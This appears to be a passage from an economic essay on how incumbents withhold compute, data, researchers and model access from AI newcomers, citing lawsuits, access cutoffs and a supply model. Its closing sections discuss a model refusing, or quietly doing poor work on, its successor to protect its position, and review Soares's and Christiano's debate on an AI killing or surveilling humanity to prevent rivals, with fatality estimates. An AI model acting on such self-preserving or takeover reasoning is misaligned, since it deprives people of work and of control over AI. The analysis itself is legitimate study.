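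Lawsuits may push these fees up. In 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A newcomer can still lawfully buy and scan books. This takes time and money, but publishers can't stop a newcomer from buying second-hand copies.

### Thomson Reuters and ROSS

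ROSS Intelligence wanted to build an AI search tool to compete with Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court decisions. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, was the leading company in the market. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each case. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) says that Thomson Reuters declined to license the content, and that ROSS then obtained training material through a third party.

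This third party, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS. Each contained a legal question and four to six court opinions that helped answer it, according to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. LegalEase used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, and its tool returned passages from the opinions themselves, which anyone may copy.

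Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. ROSS argued that its copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The trial judge revised his own 2023 decision and ruled against ROSS (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld his ruling, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use.

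ROSS lost partly because, as the court pointed out, it could have trained its tool on the freely available opinions and had used the headnotes because they were easier. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court as writing, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The Austrian publisher in the Bronner case had lost for a similar reason, since he could sell his newspaper through shops and by post.

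A substitute existed, but ROSS still closed in January 2021, more than five years before the appeal, saying that it could not afford the lawsuit. The case illustrates Hviid and Olczak's point about fixed costs, since a legal bill that Thomson Reuters could easily pay was enough to remove a much smaller competitor. ROSS might have avoided the lawsuit by writing its own questions from the opinions, but that would have been slower and more expensive, so the refusal would still have raised its costs.

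The ruling leaves most AI developers' position unsettled. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* emphasises that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, which writes new text. But the court also took into account the harm to a developing market for training data. If other courts apply that reasoning to generative AI, a data owner could refuse to license its data to a competitor and sue if the competitor trained on it anyway.

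### Data that only users can create

Records of how people use a product are much harder to replace than public text. Google learns from the links people click and how long they hover over them. A rival search engine can copy the public web, but it cannot observe Google's users, and it will not attract many users of its own until its results are good.

The government's case against Google was largely about rivals' access to users and their data. The court found that Google's contracts to be the default search engine had deprived competitors of the scale they needed to improve. The contracts kept most users, and the data they create, away from rivals, so Google did not have to refuse anyone access to its data.

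The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that the court ordered Google to share data and, for five years, to sell search results to qualified competitors. A competitor can show these results to its own users, but for no more than 40% of its searches in the first year. The court intended this to help a new search engine attract users while it improves its own results.

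AI companies can benefit too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) counted makers of AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics among the competitors that can qualify, to keep Google from carrying its dominance in search into AI. It named OpenAI as one that should qualify easily. Every qualified competitor must show each year that it still plans to compete and does not endanger users' privacy or national security.

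Competitors have waited a long time. The government sued Google in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and the court issued its final judgment in December 2025. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reports that preparations were still dragging on at the end of October 2026. In November, the committee overseeing them told the judge that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answer on search results, according to Koenig (2026) in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. AI companies would probably value that use most.

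Google has also appealed the order to share its data. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, more than six years after the lawsuit began. A newcomer that needed this data in 2020 would have had to find a substitute or shut down.

How much an AI developer needs click data like Google's depends on its product. A search engine developer needs it badly, but Moonshot and DeepSeek, without access to it, have trained models that come close to the leading ones.

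### Researchers

A company can stockpile chips and keep data secret, but its researchers can resign. California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, has barred enforcement of most non-compete clauses since 1872. These clauses forbid employees to join or start a competing business after they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and, later, several other start-ups.

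The law elsewhere does less to help newcomers hire researchers. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had paid some departing researchers not to work for a competitor for up to a year. The FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses across the United States in 2024, but a federal judge blocked the ban and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. A year away can make a researcher less valuable, since her value lies partly in knowing the latest methods. It also delays a newcomer that wants to hire her, though it doesn't stop the newcomer from hiring somebody else.

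Companies can try to outbid newcomers for researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was describing a competitor's offers, which he wanted his staff to decline. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Reported figures for such offers usually included pay that depended on future conditions.

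Meta needed researchers to improve its own models, so it seems to have hired them for their work rather than to keep them from rivals. Whatever the motive, very high pay hurts newcomers more than established companies if newcomers spend a larger share of their budget on researchers. If researchers' pay doubles, total costs rise by 10% for an established company that spends a tenth of its budget on them, and by 50% for a start-up that spends half. Williamson described the same effect from rising union wages in the coal industry.

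Yet the strategy is expensive and hard to make work. As Boudreaux argued, a bidding war mainly enriches the suppliers, in this case the researchers. They can also turn the money down. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025, and its staff initially rejected Meta's offers. But one co-founder joined Meta that October, and two others returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Start-ups and large companies can recruit from each other.

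A more effective method is to hire a whole team. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its leaders and many of its researchers, without buying the start-up. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024 for a reported $650 million, and Google did it with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion. Both start-ups had been training their own large models but gave up competing with the leading developers in that area.

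These deals removed two independent developers, but that doesn't prove exclusion was the aim. Both start-ups faced rising compute costs and might have given up anyway. British regulators reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it because they did not think Inflection was a strong competitor. In July 2025, Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the business within days.

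Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 affected compute as well as staff. Groq designed chips for running AI models, and Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder and other leaders, reportedly for about $20 billion. The licence was not exclusive and Groq stayed in business, but the deal left newcomers with one fewer alternative to Nvidia's chips that was still being developed by its original designers.

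New researchers also keep entering the field, so it is very hard for anyone to control them. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of more than 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. American companies and the US government could not have withheld these researchers from DeepSeek. The FTC has not settled whether the cloud companies' partnerships will concentrate skilled engineers in a few firms.

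### How long denial holds a newcomer back

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, are a rough guide to what developers can achieve with fewer resources. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, despite the export controls. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading closed models. Its earlier estimate of the average lag was three months.

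The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag would be nearer eight months. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that the latest open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue growth.

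The lag is short partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of this gain vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for an image-recognition task had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the figure for language models at about three. Scher's exploratory *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at developers reproducing a level of capability that others had already reached.

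If an incumbent trains a model today and a newcomer's compute stays fixed at a tenth or a hundredth of what the incumbent used, the estimates imply very different delays before the newcomer can match that model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

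A newcomer catches up faster if it can also get more chips. Suppose it starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and efficiency triples each year. If its compute also quadruples each year, the delay falls from 2.1 years to about 11 months. This may help to explain why leaky export controls have coincided with a lag of months. A newcomer can also copy published methods, or learn from the answers of leading models if their makers give it access.

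A newcomer with very little compute may gain less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the improvement appears only in large training runs. Matching an old model is also easier than overtaking its maker, which will have trained a better one in the meantime. A newcomer with an excellent model still needs many more chips to serve millions of users, and the open-weight lag does not measure a shortage of those chips.

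Compute is the input that others can most effectively withhold. Few companies make it, a newcomer can't copy it, and anyone who wants to lead the field needs so much that suppliers are bound to notice. Data comes second, because public text is too widely available to withhold, but a company can keep data about its users' behaviour private for years. For a product such as search, this can be a higher barrier than compute. Researchers are the hardest to withhold, because they can leave, teach others and start companies of their own, though a rich incumbent can still break up a start-up by hiring its team.

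## Withholding access to leading AI models

A finished AI model is a product, but other companies also use it as an input. Many applications run on a model that somebody else trained. Developers can use a model's answers to train a new model, and they increasingly use models to do work they used to give to researchers. A company with a leading model can therefore hold back a newcomer by refusing it access to the model.

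### What newcomers use a model for

Cursor, a tool for writing and editing computer code, lets programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Cursor pays to use them through an API, a connection that sends requests to the model developer's computers and returns the answers. Cursor never holds a copy of the model, so the model developer can slow, limit or end the service.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that inference becomes a bottleneck when application makers cannot switch suppliers without expensive rework, the supplier sells competing applications, and the supplier can give its rivals worse service without changing its prices. For example, it might answer their requests more slowly, accept less text in each one, or give them new features late. Such differences are hard for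 outsiders to see, and the supplier can often blame them on safety or a lack of capacity.

A model's answers are also valuable as training material. A developer can send a leading model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, which is called distillation. A quarry owner doesn't face this risk, because a customer can't make a quarry by studying the stone. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

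The newest use of leading AI models is as labour. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software in May. In a post that September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Claude could also write a large share of the code without contributing a large share of the ideas.

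If these figures are even roughly right, a newcomer gains less by hiring researchers away from established companies, because they can't bring Claude with them. Suppose a newcomer has 50 researchers, and a leading model lets each do the work of two. Without any model, it loses the equivalent of 50 researchers. If the best open-weight model lets each do the work of 1.7, it loses the equivalent of 15. The damage therefore depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one the newcomer can still get.

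### Contract terms and Anthropic's refusals in 2025

Developers mostly try to sell access without helping customers replace them. Anthropic's terms, as The American Bazaar quotes them, forbid customers from using its service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI has similar terms. A seller loses less money with such a clause than by turning the customer away, because it still collects fees for every other use.

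The clause is hard to enforce because a company collecting answers for training can send much the same requests as a company serving its own users. When OpenAI accused xAI of breaking its terms, it cited Musk's own testimony as its evidence.

In June 2025, Anthropic also ended most of the direct access to Claude that the coding-tool maker Windsurf had been buying. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason and said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of getting less than five days' notice.

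Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute. If Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted Claude, it could sell Windsurf's share to other customers, so refusing Windsurf cost it little or nothing. Anthropic had a competing product, Claude Code, launched that February. But the refusal was only partial, because Windsurf's users could still use Claude 4 in the tool by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

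Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code while they tested GPT-5. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms and did not cite security as a reason for the cutoff. OpenAI replied that it had used Claude for benchmarking and safety work, as others in the industry do, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep providing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

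OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. Losing access to Claude could hardly stop a company with leading models of its own, but it would have done more harm to a newcomer that had none.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but offered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about a dozen partners. Its stated reason was security. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software weaknesses, which attackers could exploit or defenders could repair.

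Besanson (2026) examines the commercial incentive to restrict a model in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper with the same main title as his essay with Celani. He argues that a supplier gains more from the restriction when the model is much better than the public one and when more customers lack access, so he multiplies the difference in capability by the share of paying customers without access. For Mythos Preview, he puts the difference in cybersecurity capability at 25 to 40% and the excluded share at 95%, which gives 0.24 to 0.38. He proposes that regulators examine any result above 0.2.

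Besanson still considers the restriction a legitimate safety measure. Anthropic had published the restriction's purpose, committed to a wider release once safeguards were ready, and included Google and Microsoft among the partners. A company that mainly wanted to hold back competitors would be unlikely to give its best model to Google. But Google's inclusion doesn't help a start-up left off the list, and a restriction with an honest safety purpose can still give the developer and its partners a lead.

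### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, citing xAI's violation of them and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter after Musk bought it. OpenAI added that it had to make sure customers used its forthcoming model, Astra, within those terms.

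These reasons concern trust and safety, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because SpaceX makes the competing Grok models. The two motives are hard to separate, since another round of distillation would both break OpenAI's terms and strengthen its competitor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, though not for autocomplete or background agents. This suggests that OpenAI objected more to dealing with SpaceX than to OpenAI's models appearing in Cursor.

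Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor, although a year earlier it had refused to supply a coding tool that a competitor was buying. Anthropic may have acted differently this time because it, too, now depended on SpaceX. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* cites a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity.

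Cursor had also built its own coding model, Composer 2, from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. This workaround may become harder for American companies. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told two congressional committees it would look into gradually dropping Chinese models.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned 12 November cutoff without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company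 disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. If the new protections work, OpenAI can collect fees with less risk of distillation, which is better for it than refusing access.

### When worse service pays

A supplier that still wants its rivals' fees may prefer to keep them as customers and serve its own application better. Besanson models a single supplier that sells access to its model and also runs an application. It gives that application better service than its rivals get when

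α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The values in this table are invented to show how the condition works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the model's service, not from the application maker's own work | 0.6 |
| m | Supplier's margin on each user of its own application | 1.67 |
| s_U | Share of users who choose the supplier's application | 0.4 |
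| s | Share of users who choose each rival's application | 0.1 |
| p | Price a rival pays for access | 0.3 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival buys access | 0.8 |
| q | Quality of the service a rival receives, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when q changes by 1% | 0.5 or 1.2 |

The left side is the sum of two gains for the supplier. If the supplier slightly improves its own service, its application attracts users at a rate of α × s_U × (1 − s_U). If it slightly worsens one rival's service, it gains some of that rival's users at a rate of α × s_U × s. Each new user is worth the margin m. In the example, the two gains are 0.24 and 0.04, for a total of 0.28.

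The right side measures the access fees at stake. Better service makes a rival more likely to buy, at a rate of ρ × η ÷ q, and each rival that buys pays p. When η is 0.5, a service that is 10% worse drives away about 5% of the rivals and the right side is 0.15, so the supplier favours its own application. When η is 1.2, the same change drives away about 12% and the right side rises to 0.36, so favouring its own application is no longer profitable. The supplier's choice changes at an η of about 0.93.

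The example also shows that the condition is a poor test of sabotage. Most of the left side comes from improving the supplier's own application, so a gap can open without anyone's service getting worse. The 0.04 remains even when the condition fails, and it gives the supplier a slight reason to serve rivals worse than a supplier with no application would, however easily those rivals can switch.

Besanson acknowledges that his model has one supplier while the real market has several. By his figures, Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. He uses η for everything a badly served rival might do, including closing down, moving to another supplier and splitting its requests among several. But a rival that closes leaves its users for others to win, whereas one that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic keeps competing, so OpenAI loses its fees and gains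 nothing. Software that sends each request to whichever model suits it makes such moves easier.

His estimates for real companies are weaker than the theory behind them. He sets η at 0.5 for every company by judgement and tests only values from 0.2 to 0.8, although η can decide whether the supplier favours itself at all. He reports a predicted service gap of 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but his formula gives at most about 0.05 with his stated inputs, whatever Google's share of users. The margin is probably one cause of the discrepancy. His demand model implies a margin of 1 ÷ (1 − s_U), which can never be less than 1 (it is 1.67 in the example), but he sets Google's at 0.40. He describes the results as a comparison of risks, not as measurements.

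The comparison plausibly explains why Anthropic has little reason to favour its own consumer chatbot. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses and API customers, so favouring the chatbot would risk the larger part of its income for the smaller. Besanson thinks coding tools deserve closer attention because Claude Code had 54% of that market and competed with tools built on the same Anthropic API. He knew of no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code.

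Besanson also shows that a supplier may serve everyone well at first and then let service get worse once its customers would find it expensive to leave. Before the Opus 4.7 release, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. An ordinary capacity shortage could produce the same complaints, and Besanson treats the episode as something to investigate.

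He suggests sending identical requests through a supplier's own application and through its API, at the same time of day, for months. Even a lasting difference could have a good technical reason, such as the supplier's application being faster because it runs close to the model.

### Choosing how much to publish

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that worries about a rival model, rather than about rival applications as Besanson's supplier does. This incumbent developer chooses a fee and how much to publish, from instructions and adaptation tools to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An independent application maker adapts the incumbent's model, and in the next period an entrant offers a competing one.

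Publishing more makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the application maker uses it more and gains experience. But some of the published material also helps the application maker adapt the entrant's model. Suppose that switching next year will cost the application maker $12 million if the incumbent publishes nothing and $7 million if it publishes everything, while staying will cost $8 million. If the two developers charge the same fee and each part of the material lowers the switching cost equally, the incumbent can publish up to four-fifths of it without losing the customer. If experience cuts the cost of staying to $7.5 million, the incumbent can publish up to nine-tenths.

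Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the application maker learns from using the incumbent's model. If the application maker learns little, keeping it as a customer costs too much, so the incumbent publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the incumbent still charges a high fee but withholds some material to prevent switching. If the customer learns a lot, the incumbent lowers the fee to encourage use and publishes more again, relying on the customer's experience with the model to keep it from leaving.

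In the November 2026 version of their main model, the entrant enters the market whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent limits publication to keep its customer, not to prevent entry. A newcomer might still stay out if it expected to find no customers, as in Carlton and Waldman's account of tying.

Forcing the incumbent to publish everything can backfire. If the incumbent can no longer keep the customer, it has no reason to charge a low fee today. The higher fee can reduce use of the model enough to outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if the application maker's experience carries over to the entrant's model.

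A developer that releases its models' weights can also reverse that policy, but only for future models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing the weights. A newcomer that has already downloaded Llama keeps it, whereas a supplier that sells access through an API can end that access at any time.

### A model that declines to help build its successors

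A leading model can also refuse particular tasks, such as helping a newcomer plan the training of a competing model. If the developer trained it to refuse this work for customers but do it for the developer's own staff, the developer is refusing to supply a rival. The effect is like that of a contract term against building competing models, except that the developer doesn't have to detect a violation first.

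If the model declines such work for everyone, including its own developer, the refusal gives the developer no advantage over newcomers. The refusal would count as the model's own refusal to supply only if the model had a position that a successor would threaten and declined the work to protect that position.

Declining does not prove such a motive, because training might have made the model cautious about any work that looks dangerous, or the model might have misunderstood the request. Researchers could check by giving it equally risky research unrelated to successors. A cautious model should decline both tasks, while a model protecting its position would have a reason to decline only the work on its successor.

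An open refusal also lets people respond. They can do the work themselves, use another model or, if they own the one that refused, retrain it. Deliberately poor work is harder to deal with because the developer may not notice it. It would be a constructive refusal, like charging an extravagant price for stone, and it would last longer because customers leave a bad supplier only once they realise the service is bad.

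How much a refusal matters depends on how much of the work people can still do. If a model that does a quarter of a laboratory's research stops, and the staff continue at their usual pace, a project takes a third longer. If the model does 95% of the research, the same project takes twenty times as long, unless the laboratory finds another model or hires people who still know how to do the work.

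## The argument that AI systems would stop humans building rivals

A model that refused to work on its successor to protect its own position would have much the same motive as the quarry owner who turns away a mason because she might replace him. Some researchers think powerful AI systems could have this motive towards humanity as a whole. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI actor holds a position it values, such as control of resources that help it reach its goals.
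2. People who have built one powerful AI can build another.
3. The new AI could endanger the first one's position.
4. The AI actor therefore has a reason to stop people from building it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that the AI actor has a reason to stop people, and other considerations can outweigh that reason. The quarry owner, for example, did better to supply a mason who would probably never replace him. The conclusion also leaves open how the AI actor would stop people. People can start from the same premises whether they expect it to kill everybody or to buy up the chips.

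### Soares's version

Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short version of the argument on the online forum LessWrong. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he asks why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would not leave them alone.

His main answer concerns resources. Living things contain energy, and an indifferent AI would take it if it were worth the effort of extracting. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would also freeze the Earth, even if it had no interest in the people there.

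Soares then adds rivalry as a further reason. People who have just built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could build another if nobody stopped them. The second might be able to challenge the first, even if people could not do so by themselves. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than making everything the AI owns safe against whatever they build next. In a footnote, he says killing them also sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt when they are trying to avoid detection.

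Soares therefore compares killing people with withstanding the next AI they build and with watching them. He gives no figures, and he does not consider denying people the inputs they need as a separate option, but two commenters did. One suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everybody, because eight billion people without it could not build a superintelligence any time soon, and added that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. The other thought an AI could easily seize all the advanced chips, and that it would kill people only because it feared a rival in very few situations.

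The motive also appears in recent work from Soares's institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems might cause human extinction deliberately, for example to prevent people from making powerful competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. They mention the motive only in passing and do not defend it.

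### Whether an AI would have a position to protect

One commenter asked Soares why an AI would want anything unless people gave it a goal. Others replied that people will give AIs goals. They also argued that training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals, because gathering knowledge and managing resources helps with almost any hard task.

Both replies are plausible, but the premise requires an AI whose goals extend far enough into the future for a later rival to matter. An AI that completes a task and stops loses nothing if people build a better one next year. An impatient AI would care less about a later rival, just as an impatient quarry owner has less reason to refuse the mason.

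Another commenter objected that Soares writes about "the AI" as though a single system would run the world, when several might compete with each other or trade with people. One participant replied that the systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out. Another pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples.

Competing AI actors would also face a collective action problem, which the colonial comparison leaves out. Suppose a new human-built AI would take one unit of resources from each of ten AI actors, and stopping it would use up three. Together they would gain seven units by stopping it, but none would do so alone, because it would spend three units to save one. Each would prefer to leave the task to the others. One of them might even supply the newcomer, as Google supplies chips to Anthropic, because another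 would do so if it refused. A single dominant AI actor would therefore have a clearer motive to stop newcomers than one among many.

### Whether people could build a dangerous rival

People can build one powerful AI after another today, but the argument is about what they could do after an AI actor had gained a strong position. By then that actor might control many of the chips, and people might rely on AI for most of their research.

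A commenter on Soares's post doubted that people could still compete with a superintelligence, because it would be much better than they are at building the next generation of AI. The commenter argued that it should worry mainly about whether its own successors would share its goals. Someone answered that it could face both that problem and competition from people. The commenter replied that human-built AI would matter only if progress slowed soon after the first superintelligence, so that it could not keep extending its lead.

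Suppose the first AI doubles its capability every year, and people start three years later with a system that improves equally fast. The newcomer will always have an eighth of the leader's capability. But if capability has a ceiling, the newcomer will reach it three years after the leader.

But a rival can be dangerous without catching up. A newcomer to a market must attract enough customers to cover its costs, whereas a much weaker side in a conflict can do serious damage if attacking is easier than defending. One defender of Soares's conclusion was confident that an army of a billion would hardly notice an army of a hundred, but less confident that an AI would hardly notice a rival with a trillionth of its compute. Nobody has observed such a conflict, so both sides of the argument are relying on intuition.

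Soares told one critic that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, a small human project could also become dangerous before anyone noticed, which supports his argument. But the first AI would have gone through the same rapid growth earlier and might already be too powerful for a rival to threaten, which weakens it.

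### The cost of guarding against people

The critic, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources today at $100 a year.

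Another commenter suggested that an AI civilisation might spend such a sum on several superintelligent police for every person. The police could also look after people and control the technology around them. The commenter thought this would use little energy compared with what people's bodies use. A similar proposal adds controls inside every computer and robot.

These claims are reasonable for an AI actor that has spread far beyond Earth. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of that is about 48,000 watts for each of eight billion people. A human body uses about 100 watts and an Nvidia H100 chip about 700, so an AI actor that had captured the sun's output could run nearly seventy such chips for every person with a trillionth of it.

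On Earth today, the same policy would need more electricity than the world generates. One H100 for each person would use 5.6 trillion watts, while average world generation is about 3.5 trillion watts. An AI actor could save most of this electricity by watching only the people able to build a powerful AI. If there were 100,000 of them, one chip each would use 70 million watts, which a single large data centre can use. But the AI actor would have to know who they were, and they might secretly train others.

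Monitoring may not have to cover every person. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the estimated total for Kimi K2.5. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and the coalition would restrict some research.

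Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. If human governments could carry it out, an AI actor with better surveillance probably could too, so monitoring seems easier than Soares suggests. But the plan relies on cooperation from powerful states, and Scher and colleagues warn that better AI methods could make it less effective. The plan is also meant to last only until people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades, whereas an AI actor protecting its position might have to keep people under control for as long as they existed.

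Even excellent monitoring can fail over a very long period. If the chance of a failure is one in a billion each year, the chance of at least one failure over five billion years, roughly the remaining life of the sun, is more than 99%. A failure would matter only if the project that escaped detection could still threaten an AI actor that had spent all that time growing.

Soares's defenders can also accept that guarding against people would take few resources. A completely indifferent AI would still choose between guarding against people and killing them by which used fewer resources, however little both used. Suppose it has a trillion units of resources and monitoring people uses one unit. If there is still a one-in-a-billion chance that people build something that destroys a tenth of what it owns, its expected loss is another 100 units. The AI would then expect to lose 101 units by leaving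 people alive, so it would kill them if that used fewer.

This reply works only if the AI is completely indifferent to human survival. If it valued human survival at more than about one ten-billionth of its resources, it would keep people alive in this example. Christiano makes the same point more generally, arguing that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference about people decides the outcome. He thinks AI systems could plausibly have such a preference, because people built them and their preferences form in a messy way.

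Soares answered that his post was only about an indifferent AI. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it might replace people with a version it liked better. In the post, he says that making an AI care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as making it safe altogether. The dispute over monitoring therefore depends partly on what an AI would value, which neither man claims to have settled.

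Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems that each needed to grow quickly or seize resources. He also thought a weak AI might kill many people because it had no other reliable way to ensure they were not a threat, but that this reason would hardly matter for a very powerful AI.

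### How much the motive adds to the danger

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die for different reasons if misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict badly with their developers' intentions, took over. He guesses that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

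| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that makes Earth unliveable or uses it for materials | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Seizing and keeping power, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

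Greenblatt gives no separate estimate for deaths caused by an AI preventing people from building a rival. They would belong in the last row, together with killings to win the takeover and deaths from failed attempts. Even if an AI's desire to keep its power caused every extinction in that row, it would account for only about four of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk. It could account for a larger share of deaths short of extinction, since the row covers roughly half of those Greenblatt expects.

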